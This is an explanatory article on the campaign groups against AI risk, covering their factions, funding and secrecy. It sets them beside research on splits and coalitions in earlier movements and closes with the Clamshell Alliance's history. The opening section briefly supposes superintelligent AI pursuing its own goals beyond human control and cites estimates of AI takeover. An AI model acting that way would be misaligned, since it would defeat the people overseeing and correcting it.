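# Factions, secrecy and splits in the movement against AI risk

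## The groups that campaign on AI risk

The movement against AI risk is a network of researchers, donors, lobbyists, protesters and AI company employees who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and want to prevent it. It has no central body. Its members have briefed parliaments, blocked office doors, signed joint statements and paid for election campaigns, and they have often quarrelled over which of these tactics to use.

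Most of these groups worry above all about superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Developers have no reliable way to steer such a system, so campaigners fear it would pursue goals of its own and that people could not stop it. Many expect it to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same.

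Estimates of the danger vary, partly because they measure different things. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots, thinks the risk of an AI takeover may be as high as 50% if the world takes no significant additional precautions. A takeover need not end in extinction, and Christiano's figure is conditional, so the two men may disagree less than it appears.

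Campaigners also want different remedies. Christiano would probably slow development now. So would Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who in September 2026 called for a global slowdown, according to *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* in The New York Times. Andrea Miotti, founder of the British campaign group ControlAI, replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that reaching superintelligence more slowly has the same outcome, and that only a worldwide ban removes the threat. A third demand is a pause, which can be combined with a ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety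 rules.

People who think the risk is high also differ on whether to work with the companies at all. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, while Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two firms of "gambling with our lives" (quoted in McQue's 2026 guide for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing*).

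### Who does what

Many people on opposite sides of these questions came from the same communities. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that users of the online forum LessWrong took human-level AI seriously in the 2010s, before the mainstream did. The forum's readership overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then funds it. Greg Brockman reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group before co-founding OpenAI. He has since helped found Leading the Future, a political fund that, according to NPR, campaigns against candidates who want to regulate AI.

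Research institutes supply the movement with arguments and draft policies. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Its staff now write treaties, although NPR still describes the institute by its earlier mathematical work on making AI safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead safely, while people keep the AI applications they already have. GovAI, a policy institute about ten years old, has a more neutral mission. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it helps decision-makers navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI.

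The main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also pays for work on biosecurity and other causes that effective altruists favour. Its founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded that company with her brother Dario. The field that Coefficient Giving supports is small. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that in Washington it consists of a handful of advocacy organisations that share a narrow set of tactics, but expects donations from AI company employees to surge once their firms go public.

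Professional campaign groups try to influence officials and public opinion. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, makes grants and organised the March 2023 open letter that asked for a pause. The Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022, was behind a May 2023 statement on extinction risk that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed. The center is careful about its associations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from November 2025, reports that the center hired the podcaster John Sherman to run public engagement and quickly parted with him over an earlier remark that burning down AI labs was the "proper reaction" to the risk.

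The protest groups are newer and more loosely organised. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It is a network of local organisations that hold small, lawful demonstrations outside company offices and ask for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. Stop AI followed in 2024, after PauseAI's leaders, by PauseAI's account, refused to let Stop AI's founders break the law. It is best known for blocking OpenAI's doors. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, launched Evitable in 2025 to inform the public about large-scale risks from AI and organise people around the issue.

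The last group is AI companies that began with promises of safety. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. Dario Amodei left it to start Anthropic in 2021 and has presented Anthropic as the safety-first firm. Anthropic lobbies for regulation and pays for political campaigns while building some of the most capable systems in the world, so some campaigners treat it as an ally and others as a target.

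### ControlAI

Transformer judges ControlAI the most professionalised of the activist groups. ControlAI has described its methods in unusual detail. It began in October 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up. In Britain it is a nonprofit company. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction.

ControlAI ran its first three campaigns in quick succession, and one of them was about deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk from superintelligence. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, says the organisation counts it as a failure if staff spend time promoting other concerns, such as job loss or AI ethics. The paper uses environmentalism as a cautionary example, arguing that the movement welcomed anyone with warm feelings about the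 environment, became entangled with anti-capitalist groups and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped with climate change.

ControlAI uses a method from sales. An adviser approaches a lawmaker cold, explains the risk in a meeting and closes by asking for a signature on a short public statement. The group then tracks the share of lawmakers who sign and tries to raise it. It had fewer than 15 staff in 2025 and had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026 (Miotti, 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). About half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign, and more than 125 had done so by July (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). The estimate of half is ControlAI's own, and lawmakers who accept a meeting about human extinction are probably more receptive than the rest of Parliament.

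They also signed a statement milder than ControlAI's real aim, which is a ban on superintelligent AI. They agreed that such AI would compromise national and global security, and asked the government to keep a promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The statement does not mention a ban. ControlAI put the ban in a separate bill, which it drafted with help from a parliamentary lawyer, as its *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. Within three days more than 70 MPs and peers had signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Fewer may have signed the letter than the statement because it demanded more, or just because there was less time to collect names. The government refused to support the bill, and bills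 of this type very rarely become law anyway, as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out.

ControlAI now wants about $50 million a year. Miotti and colleagues think this would give roughly a 10% chance of an international ban, and that $500 million would raise the chance to about 30%. They say these probabilities come mostly from gut feeling.

### The politics around them

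These groups are one camp in a much larger argument. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, President Trump had rejected it, and populists on the left and right had come to share the goal of reining in the industry. NPR and the Higher Ground Institute each published a guide to the debate that autumn. The institute's guide, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), sorts the field into six factions.

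| Camp in Gage's map | What it holds | Nearest group in NPR's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI means abundance; regulation protects incumbents and helps China | Effective accelerationists and the tech right |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading companies need binding rules now | Safetyists; effective altruists |
| AI Ethics | Harms that AI already causes, such as bias and surveillance, should come first | AI ethics |
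| AI Populists | The trouble lies in who controls AI, more than in the technology | No separate group |
| MAGA Populists | Big Tech threatens jobs, children and traditional values | Populist right |
| Pragmatists | Influence comes through the wording of bills, not through campaigns | No clear match |

NPR splits the safety camp in two: effective altruists, who provide the money, and "safetyists", who do the research and publicly call for regulation. This distinction is hard to maintain, since NPR counts Yudkowsky as an effective altruist although he is known for demanding a shutdown of AI development, not for giving out grants. Gage describes a single camp with MIRI's "purists" on one side and Coefficient Giving and Anthropic on the other, which better explains who quarrels with whom. The line between AI safety and AI ethics is also blurred, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas treat the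 two as overlapping communities in tension.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "safety". Gage lists four uses of it in the September edition of her guide. The AI safety camp means preventing extinction, AI ethicists mean protection from bias and discrimination, and MAGA populists mean protecting children, while the tech right sees the word as a cover for rules that would favour established firms. "Accountability" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either technical tests of AI models or antitrust cases and subpoenas. A senator and a researcher can therefore both support "AI safety" and not discover that they want different laws until someone drafts a bill.

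Campaigners disagree about whether to exploit this ambiguity. The AI populists, as Gage describes them, treat deepfakes, surveillance and job losses both as real harms and as a way to recruit people for larger demands about wealth and power. ControlAI refuses to recruit this way because it expects supporters who merely dislike AI to settle for half-measures. The broader approach has had at least one clear success, in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill after opposition that ran from Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. But the moratorium's opponents don't all want the same policies. At a Washington conference in September 2026, Sanders asked for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI.

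### Coalitions, factions and splits

An alliance of this sort is a coalition when organisations work together on a shared aim but keep their own leadership, money and other goals. American groups that want to hold AI companies accountable for harm to children form a coalition, even though Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, supports online age checks and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes them.

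Both guides use "faction" for entire camps. Strictly, a faction is an organised group within an organisation or movement that contests the larger body's aims, tactics or leadership, as MIRI's allies do within AI safety. A schism, or split, happens when a faction leaves or its opponents expel it, and the faction usually then founds a rival group. Stop AI, for example, split from PauseAI.

Many coalitions are based on a short founding document that members sign and that defines what they agree on. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is one such document, and its supporters range from Conservative peers to Scottish Greens. The range is probably this wide partly because the statement does not mention a ban.

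The groups also differ in tactics. An inside strategy seeks influence through access to companies and officials, as ControlAI does when it briefs members of Parliament. An outside strategy puts public pressure on them, as PauseAI does when it holds a demonstration at an AI company's office. Few groups use only one strategy. ControlAI organises no demonstrations, but its supporters have sent lawmakers more than 200,000 messages.

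### Three kinds of secrecy

Campaigns also keep things from people, and it matters what they keep and from whom.

Research that could do harm if it spread is usually called an information hazard. MIRI left much of its work unpublished for some years for this reason. The policy may keep a dangerous idea from AI developers, but it also keeps the idea from anyone who might find a mistake in it.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a joint text of left and right that its organisers drafted in private. Privacy lets negotiators make concessions without answering to their own side for each one, but outsiders see only the result and have to guess who gave up what.

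Secret backing is money, staff or direction that a campaign receives from another body without clearly disclosing it to the public. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, held roughly $50 million in September 2026 and had named no donors, according to Gage. Transformer, by contrast, states in its guide to the protest groups that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher.

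The Bundestag's lobby register lists donations as ControlAI's main source of funds, and TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* names the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among its backers. ControlAI wrote the bill that Sobel introduced in the Commons and advised on Bernie Sanders's American bill, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Ji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, complains that neither sponsor's press materials mentioned this, and adds that the group's one publicly named funder led an early investment round in Anthropic. Ji writes as an opponent and has had to correct the article, whose headline overstated ControlAI's role in the American bill. ControlAI had published its draft on its website before Sobel introduced the bill, and Sobel thanked the group in the Commons, but the sponsors'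 press releases did not say who wrote the British text.

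## What studies of earlier movements found about splits, secrecy and coalitions

Sociologists have studied activists' quarrels over aims, money and tactics for more than a century, mostly through case studies of one organisation or a handful. The American sociologist William Gamson took a more systematic approach in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which compared 53 groups and is still the usual starting point for arguments about whether splits do harm.

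### Gamson's 53 groups

*What Works?* (Fuller, 2005), a review of research on nonviolent action, reports that Gamson drew his sample at random from the hundreds of protest organisations that existed in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He called them challenging groups, because each was trying to mobilise new supporters against an opponent outside its own ranks. Some were revolutionaries who wanted to replace the government, and others were labour organisations that wanted concessions from employers. Gamson asked the same questions about each group's aims, organisation, tactics and fate, and answered them from histories written by others wherever he could. In *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly, 1981), he repeated the book's admission that, with this method, "we have ripped each from its historical context."

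Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it represented, and it won new advantages if those people got what the group had asked for. He called it co-optation when opponents accepted a group but conceded nothing, and pre-emption when they made concessions but did not accept the group. Goldstone (2004) points out that on this view a movement that moves from outside politics to inside has succeeded in one sense, even if it gets none of its policies, though many activists would call that selling out. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, adds that factions within one organisation may disagree about its goals, and so about whether it has succeeded.

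Fuller counts a group as successful on the measure of new advantages if it achieved most or all of what it sought. About 26 of the 53 groups (49%) did.

Gamson measured internal conflict only by whether a group had suffered a formal schism, as Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) note in *Infighting and Insurrection*, their review of research on quarrels within movements. He believed that nearly all groups quarrel and that the successful ones find ways to settle their disputes. Groups that couldn't tended to split, and groups that split tended to fail. "That factional splits are a concomitant of failure is clear enough," he wrote. He was claiming only that splits accompany failure, which is less than readers have often taken from the sentence.

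Steedly and Foley (1979) reanalysed the same data in *The success of protest groups*, using statistical models that weigh several influences at once. Their models accounted for most of the variation in how far the 53 groups succeeded. Groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed. Groups with many strong alliances did better than groups that fought alone, and whether a group had used violence added little to the prediction. Jack Goldstone objected in 1980 that Gamson had neglected standard statistical techniques, and argued that a group's organisation and tactics mattered much less than whether it made its demands during a national crisis. Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof reanalysed the data in 1992. By Fuller's account, they confirmed that groups were less likely to succeed if they split or if they wanted to displace their opponents.

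These papers test Gamson's calculations but add no groups to his 53. About 26 successes are too few to separate the effects of aims, alliances, size, violence and schism with much confidence. The sample also ends in 1945, before the civil rights movement, television or the modern campaigning charity.

### Whether splits cause failure

Frey and his colleagues attributed the pattern to rival factions, which compete for the same money and members and end up spending more time fighting each other than fighting their opponents. Doug McAdam reached a similar conclusion in his 1982 history of the civil rights movement, which describes disputes that drained once-effective organisations of the unity and energy they needed to keep protesting.

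But failure can also cause splits. When a campaign is losing, its members look for someone to blame, its donors gradually stop giving, and a faction with a different plan has little to lose by leaving. A group's aims may also cause both. Revolutionary groups usually lost, and if they also quarreled more than groups with modest demands, splits would be correlated with failure even if they did no damage. Researchers can partly adjust for a group's aims in a statistical model, but they can't establish whether the split or the failure came first unless someone has dated both.

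Fewer than 30% of the groups Gamson studied had been in violent clashes. Those that fought back succeeded slightly more often than average, while those that only suffered attacks all failed. Gamson thought that groups turned to violence because they were already gaining ground and had grown impatient. Many readers concluded instead that violence works, and he complained in 1981 that few of the people who cited him had noticed his argument. Similarly, groups that split and then failed may have split because they were already failing.

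Ghaziani and Kretschmer think researchers have also blurred the difference between infighting and splitting. Infighting is argument among people who still belong to the same group or movement. It comes before a split but need not lead to one, and it can be useful. Gay and lesbian organisers, for example, settled whom their movement was for by arguing at length over whether the title of a march on Washington should mention bisexual and transgender people. A group that avoids such arguments may only postpone them. Still, infighting can do harm even when nobody leaves. American feminists were so divided over pornography in the 1980s and 1990s that their organisations took little part in the main policy campaigns about it, which gave religious conservatives an advantage.

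Some scholars go further and defend splits. Gerlach (1971), an anthropologist, mocked a commentator who had declared Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the main radical student group of the 1960s, doomed because it had divided in two. Gerlach observed that cells also divide, and that is how organisms grow. SDS was a poor example, because it never recovered from its split, but the general point is stronger, since Gerlach was thinking about whole movements and Gamson counted organisations. If a group of 1,000 people breaks into one of 700 and one of 500, because the new group attracts people the old one put off, Gamson's method would count this as a schism in a weakened organisation, even though the movement has grown by 200.

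Fuller cites some evidence that movements benefit from variety. In the civil rights movement, one organisation fought in the courts, another brought in students willing to risk arrest at sit-ins, and a third ran many of the mass campaigns. Radical groups may also make moderate ones look more acceptable, which is known as the radical flank effect. But organisations can specialise without having split from one another, so this evidence supports having many groups more than it supports breaking up existing ones.

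### Why organisations split

In influential work from 1966, Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that exclusive organisations are much more likely to split than inclusive ones. The two types differ in how much they ask of their members. Inclusive organisations ask for little, so anyone can join quickly, belong to other groups and hold unorthodox opinions. Exclusive organisations put newcomers through a long trial period, expect them to accept the group's principles and leadership, and take up most of their time.

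On this theory, a dissenter in an inclusive group can do less, or work with another group, without leaving. A member of an exclusive group who rejects the official line has to submit, fight or leave, and those who leave have usually put too much into the cause to drop it, so they start a rival group. In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, the exclusive group has closed off "voice" and left only "exit". If so, the groups that work hardest to keep their doctrine pure should split most often.

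A fairly open organisation can also split when it has to take an official position, as the National Organization for Women (NOW), an American feminist group, did. Early in its history, NOW decided to support abortion rights at the urging of radical chapters on the East Coast. Conservative members from Ohio walked out and later founded the Women's Equity Action League. Many trade unionists also left after NOW endorsed a constitutional amendment guaranteeing women legal equality, which would have invalidated special labour protections for women. Within a few years, the league had adopted abortion rights too. By then NOW's prominence had made abortion rights a standard feminist position, so the split may have mattered less to the movement's direction than to the people who walked out.

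Deborah Balser thought explanations of this kind focused too much on what happened inside organisations. In 1997 she compared four organisations that had split: SDS; the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights group; the American Federation of Labor (AFL), a union federation; and Earth First!, a radical environmental group. According to Ghaziani and Kretschmer's summary, she found that disputes didn't inevitably lead to a split, and that outside pressures helped determine whether they did.

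Balser identified four kinds of pressure. A political opening, such as a new ally in government or a chance to pass a law, can divide those who want to take it from those who think it is a trap. Governments may infiltrate or repress a group, and established institutions may press it to moderate its views. Money, meeting places and media attention can arrive or disappear. A potential partner organisation in the movement may appeal to one faction and repel another. Christian Davenport's later study of the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist organisation, likewise found that repression and infighting together destroyed it.

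Balser's account is more convincing than one based on personality clashes, because organisations quarrel constantly but rarely split. But all four organisations in the study split, so it can't show how often groups stay intact under the same pressures. The splits were also not always permanent. The unions that broke away from the AFL became the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), which eventually merged with the AFL after the AFL had broadened its political programme to look more like the CIO's.

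Groups can also divide without a quarrel. Gerlach (2001) notes that some groups deliberately spin off new ones, and that others form when people inspired by a movement start their own. A new organisation with familiar people in it may therefore be a sign of expansion. Readers can tell by checking whether the founders left against the wishes of those who stayed.

### What secrecy costs

The German sociologist Georg Simmel begins *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906) by observing that people can't deal with one another unless they know something about each other. A merchant, for example, knows that a trading partner wants to buy at the lowest price and sell at the highest. Nobody knows everything about anyone, so people make up the difference with trust, which Simmel places halfway between knowledge and ignorance.

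Members of a secret society must trust each other a great deal, because any of them can betray the rest. Simmel argued that such a society therefore binds its members closely together and separates them from everyone else. It also tends towards central command, sometimes under leaders whose names ordinary members don't know. He regarded secrecy as mostly a passing stage, useful to new movements too weak to survive in the open and to old ones in decline. Secrecy causes political trouble even when the secret is harmless, because authorities tend to assume that people who hide are plotting against them.

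Simmel argued from scattered historical examples. Bonnie Erickson compared cases systematically in 1981 and disagreed with him about hierarchy. She argued that when discovery is dangerous, people recruit those they already trust, so a secret organisation will be as hierarchical or as loose as the friendships, families or workplaces it grew out of. She also argued that different kinds of risk produce different structures.

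Recruiting only friends of friends makes a group hard to infiltrate, but its members are likely to have similar backgrounds and opinions, and perhaps none of them will question an assumption they all share. Most AI campaigners don't face the dangers Erickson had in mind. They keep research, draft texts or donors' names private, and discovery usually just embarrasses them. Her argument should apply best to groups that plan illegal protests, and less well to a think tank that withholds its papers.

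Neither Simmel nor Erickson measured how secrecy affects the quality of decisions, but research on leadership gives some indirect evidence. Fuller reports that the sociologist Marshall Ganz, drawing largely on the campaigns of the United Farm Workers in California, concluded that leaders choose better strategies when they must answer to members at regular, open meetings. He also concluded that teams do better when they combine insiders, who know the people they represent, with outsiders, who bring information from elsewhere. A secretive group loses some of both advantages, because its members can't object to a plan they haven't seen and outsiders can't point out mistakes in it. However, Ganz's conclusions rest largely on one successful union and may not apply as well to other groups, and some plans, such as a surprise protest, depend on secrecy.

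### Groups that say they have no leaders

Power can be hard to see even in a group that hides nothing. Many groups in the women's liberation movement of the late 1960s rejected formal leadership as a copy of the society they opposed. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Jo Freeman (1972), an American feminist who belonged to the movement, argues that these groups had leaders anyway, because any group that meets for long enough develops some way of dividing tasks and influence. If the group refuses to write that structure down, it will have an informal one.

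Freeman thought that in practice influence goes to a circle of friends. They talk between meetings, agree on things beforehand and listen to each other more than to anyone else, though they may not intend to take over. Other members sense that decisions are made somewhere but don't know how to take part, and they can't remove the people in charge because nobody appointed them. Journalists make this worse when they want someone to interview and pick a spokeswoman the group never chose. Her colleagues resent her for it but can't replace her.

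Freeman proposed that groups make their structure explicit and put it under democratic control. She thought they should delegate particular tasks to particular people, make those people answer to the members, and rotate the jobs. They should also share information as widely and as often as possible, because people who know more than others have more power.

Cathy Levine, an anarchist feminist, accepted that Freeman wrote in good faith but found her essay destructive. Levine's reply, *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), defends small leaderless groups against what she saw as a distorted portrait of them. Freeman wrote from experience and did not compare groups systematically, so her essay can't show that formal organisations avoid informal cliques, and many plainly have them. Freeman's more limited point still holds, because elections and written rules give members more ways to challenge a clique.

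### How coalitions form, last and win

A lack of structure also makes it harder for a group to work with others. Someone has to attend the coalition's meetings and speak for the group, which is difficult if every decision requires the whole membership. Nella Van Dyke and Bryan Amos reviewed well over a hundred studies in *Social movement coalitions* (2017). They report that groups with a division of labour and professional leaders join coalitions more readily, while groups committed to shared decision-making may struggle. Organisational structure is one of five kinds of influence they identify on whether a coalition forms, along with social ties, ideology and identity, the political environment, and resources.

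Studies of coalitions particularly stress ties between organisations. People with connections in several organisations, whom researchers call bridge builders, can introduce groups that distrust each other and explain each side's concerns. Past collaborations and the personal connections of five activists explain which organisations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the American invasion of Iraq. Without bridge builders, groups that seem like natural allies may ignore each other. Feminist organisations in Berlin never joined forces with striking day care workers, partly because nobody in those organisations argued for it.

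Organisations with broad goals also join coalitions more easily than single-issue ones. ControlAI, by contrast, treats work on other causes as a failure. The finding doesn't show that ControlAI is mistaken, because a group that has enough support without a coalition can avoid the compromises of joining one.

How much the members of a coalition must agree depends on what they do together. Van Dyke and Amos cite evidence that shared ideology is one of the most important conditions for a coalition, and is sometimes enough to create one by itself. Public Welfare Foundation (2025) adds that coalition members offer better terms to people who share their beliefs. But the American clean food movement of the late nineteenth century united groups that had very little in common. Western farmers joined because they feared big business in the East, temperance campaigners because they thought impure food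 led to drinking, and a consumers' league because it believed women had a duty to protect the household. They could all campaign for the same measures while giving their own reasons.

Van Dyke and Amos reconcile these findings by distinguishing loose coalitions from close ones. Groups that only appear at the same event or support the same demand can disagree about nearly everything else, but groups that meet often and plan together need much more in common. A formal anti-war coalition in the Netherlands, for instance, argued so much over strategy and message that it had trouble mobilising people. The lawmakers who sign ControlAI's statement form a loose coalition, since it asks them for little beyond a signature. Robert Benford found that disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement over how to present an issue could both help and hurt, which suggests that even close partners may gain something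 from arguing.

Threats also bring groups together. Attempts to close local abortion clinics united chapters of NOW in Cleveland that had been divided by class, and government repression in South Korea led pro-democracy groups to form alliances. This seems to contradict Balser's finding that repression could break organisations up, but both may be right. Members of a single organisation have to agree on one response to a threat, whereas members of a coalition can each respond in their own way and still help one another.

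Money has a similarly mixed effect. Groups look for partners when they are short of it, but working with partners takes time and staff that poor groups can't spare, so on balance coalitions are more likely when resources are plentiful. A rich partner can also change what a poor one asks for. The Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their main demand, autonomy, and emphasised pollution and economic exploitation to win support from international organisations such as Greenpeace and Amnesty International, which became powerful allies.

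Once a coalition exists, the same things help it last, as does the trust its members build by working together. One coalition of religious groups held sessions at which ordinary supporters questioned the people who had acted on their behalf, which kept leaders and supporters aligned. A network of unions and environmental groups in Wisconsin lasted ten years, largely because the unions provided staff and communications. It collapsed when that support declined and old disagreements resurfaced. A coalition can also dissolve because its purpose is gone, or seems to be. An American anti-war coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leaders as the source of the problem.

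An alliance can also fail without either side changing its mind, if an issue the partners agreed to leave alone becomes impossible to ignore. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, worked with NOW in the early 1970s on equal rights and on violence against women. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central question for feminists, the group had increasing trouble finding partners.

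Much less is known about whether coalitions succeed. Broad ones seem to do better. Campaigns against privatisation and austerity in El Salvador and Costa Rica were more successful when the unions brought in students, teachers, churches and others. A comparison of 14 protests found that turnout was higher when one organisation did the planning and the rest recruited. But a popular cause will attract more partners and also win more often, so breadth may partly reflect strength the campaign already had. Van Dyke and Amos say that research on success is thin and that few studies look at right-wing coalitions. The literature is therefore little help in predicting how an alliance of left and right will behave.

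### Predictions for the cases

These findings come mostly from American and European movements for rights, wages or peace, and some rest on a single case. They still lead to testable predictions about later campaigns.

- Organisations that demand doctrinal agreement and most of a member's time will split more often than those that tolerate other loyalties, as Zald and Ash argued.
- Splits will tend to follow a change outside the group, such as arrests, new money or a political opening. If they mostly arise from old quarrels with no such trigger, Balser's account is weaker than it looks.
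- If Gerlach is right, a faction that leaves will recruit people whom the original group could not. If Frey and his colleagues are right, the two groups will compete for the same supporters and both will shrink.
- Groups without formal leaders will have trouble settling disputes over tactics, because nobody has the recognised authority to decide and nobody can remove the people who decide in practice.
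- Secrecy will make mistakes last longer, and if outsiders uncover a secret the group will lose more trust than it would have lost by disclosing it.
- Groups that disagree deeply will be able to sign the same short text, but will fall out when they have to run a campaign together or answer a question the text left open.
- Coalitions that depend on one threat, one funder or a few well-connected people will weaken when they lose them.

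## The Clamshell Alliance: a split over consensus and civil disobedience

The Clamshell Alliance was a coalition of New England groups that tried to stop the construction of a nuclear power station in the coastal town of Seabrook, New Hampshire. It formed in 1976 and split in 1979. Its quarrels are unusually well documented. Downey (1986), in *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, drew on meetings he attended in 1978 and 1979 and on the alliance's files, which he later found decaying in a Massachusetts barn.

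### Founding principles and the consensus rule

Seabrook's residents had voted 768 to 632 against the station at a town meeting. Governor Meldrim Thomson encouraged the utility, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, to build its two reactors anyway, as The Harvard Crimson reported in May 1977. In July 1976 a Seabrook citizens' group and 14 others founded the alliance. They modeled it on the protest at Wyhl in West Germany, where 28,000 people had forced their way onto a nuclear site in 1975 and stayed for more than a year, until the authorities abandoned the plant.

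The Clamshell Alliance's members promised in their *Founding Statement* (1976) to stop the Seabrook plant through "direct, non-violent action", which included site occupations and other means that "put life before property". They also promised to reassert citizens' right to decide the future of their own communities. These two aims were compatible as long as people near Seabrook welcomed the occupations.

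Anyone who wanted to occupy the site had to attend several hours of nonviolence training. Each class of 15 to 20 people then became an affinity group, a self-governing team that carried its own food and shelter and sent a representative to joint meetings.

The alliance made decisions by consensus, without voting. Two staff members of a Quaker peace organisation, Sukie Rice and Elizabeth Boardman, had suggested the method. *The Theology of Consensus* (Kauffman, 2015) traces it to Quaker worship, in which members talk and wait until they find a unity they believe comes from God. Rice and Boardman left out the theology. The organisers hoped a formal process would protect them from the hidden cliques Freeman had described, without putting anyone in charge.

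By Downey's account, an important proposal went through several stages:

1. Local groups discussed it until nobody in them objected.
2. Their representatives took the results to regional meetings and to a coordinating committee, which met monthly. They could report what their groups had decided but had no authority to decide for them.
3. New proposals went back to the local groups, so an alliance-wide decision took at least two months. Congresses, held every few months, debated the largest questions.
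4. Before any decision, the person running the meeting asked for objections. Members with minor doubts could record them or stand aside, and the proposal would still pass.
5. A member with a serious objection of principle could block the proposal. It then failed unless the others found a version the objector could accept, or the objector gave way.

In theory, one person could therefore stop the whole alliance, but blocking took stamina. Diane Clancy, who trained protesters, describes one attempt in the Clamshell Alliance's *Western Massachusetts Region Clamshell, Trainers, and MNS*. At a congress in 1977, members from the coast around Seabrook reported that their neighbours did not want another occupation. Clancy and two other women blocked the plan to hold one. They held out alone for about three hours, while men from the steering committee took turns begging them to stop, and the women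 gave in at around 3 a.m. Members used the term "consensus by attrition" for decisions that went to whoever stayed longest.

### From mass arrests to a legal rally

Police arrested 18 people at the first occupation, on 1 August 1976, and 180 at the second, three weeks later. On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 people walked onto the site. Thomson had called the plan disguised terrorism, but he let them occupy everything outside a fenced compound. They flew kites and threw frisbees. The next day police arrested the 1,414 who remained, and many refused to pay bail. The state held hundreds of them in National Guard armories for almost two weeks before Thomson agreed to release them on favourable terms. Within a year, activists elsewhere in the country had founded about three dozen similar alliances.

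Many members now expected each occupation to be ten times larger than the last. In November 1977 they pledged in a revised *Declaration of Nuclear Resistance* to return and blockade or occupy the site until the project ended. *Summer at Seabrook* (Bove, 1978) reports that the alliance had 53 local groups by the following spring. The alliance trained more than 5,000 people for an occupation due to start on 24 June.

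Thomas Rath, the state's attorney general, then offered the site for a legal rally, provided that everyone left afterwards. Downey writes that the offer came too late for the whole alliance to reach consensus. Cindy Girvani Leerer, who sat on the coordinating committee, recalls in the Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath* that representatives first consulted their local groups in the usual way and turned the offer down. The press then warned of violent outsiders, and all but one of the local landowners who had offered staging areas withdrew. At an emergency meeting, members from the coast said they could no longer support an occupation. The committee reversed the decision by consensus, having done little to consult members beyond trying to reach them by phone. The alliance had a procedure for emergency decisions, but members had adopted it that spring for use if police arrested the committee.

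Supporters of the reversal argued that an occupation against residents' wishes would break the promise to let communities decide. They doubted they could keep thousands of people disciplined without a nearby place to assemble them. The committee also feared that a refusal would make the alliance look interested only in breaking the law.

Opponents replied that the committee had made a decision that belonged to the members, many of whom had spent months preparing. They also saw no sign that a rally held with the state's permission would stop construction. Some formed a caucus called Clams for Democracy, according to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, a history by a former alliance staff member.

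The rally attracted 18,000 to 20,000 people, including many residents who would have stayed away from anything illegal. Leerer still defends the decision as necessary, but she takes seriously the objection that the civil rights movement would have achieved much less if it had stopped its demonstrations because many people in the American South were afraid of them. She answers that civil rights organisers, unlike the Clamshell Alliance, kept their local supporters.

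### Fences and the break of 1979

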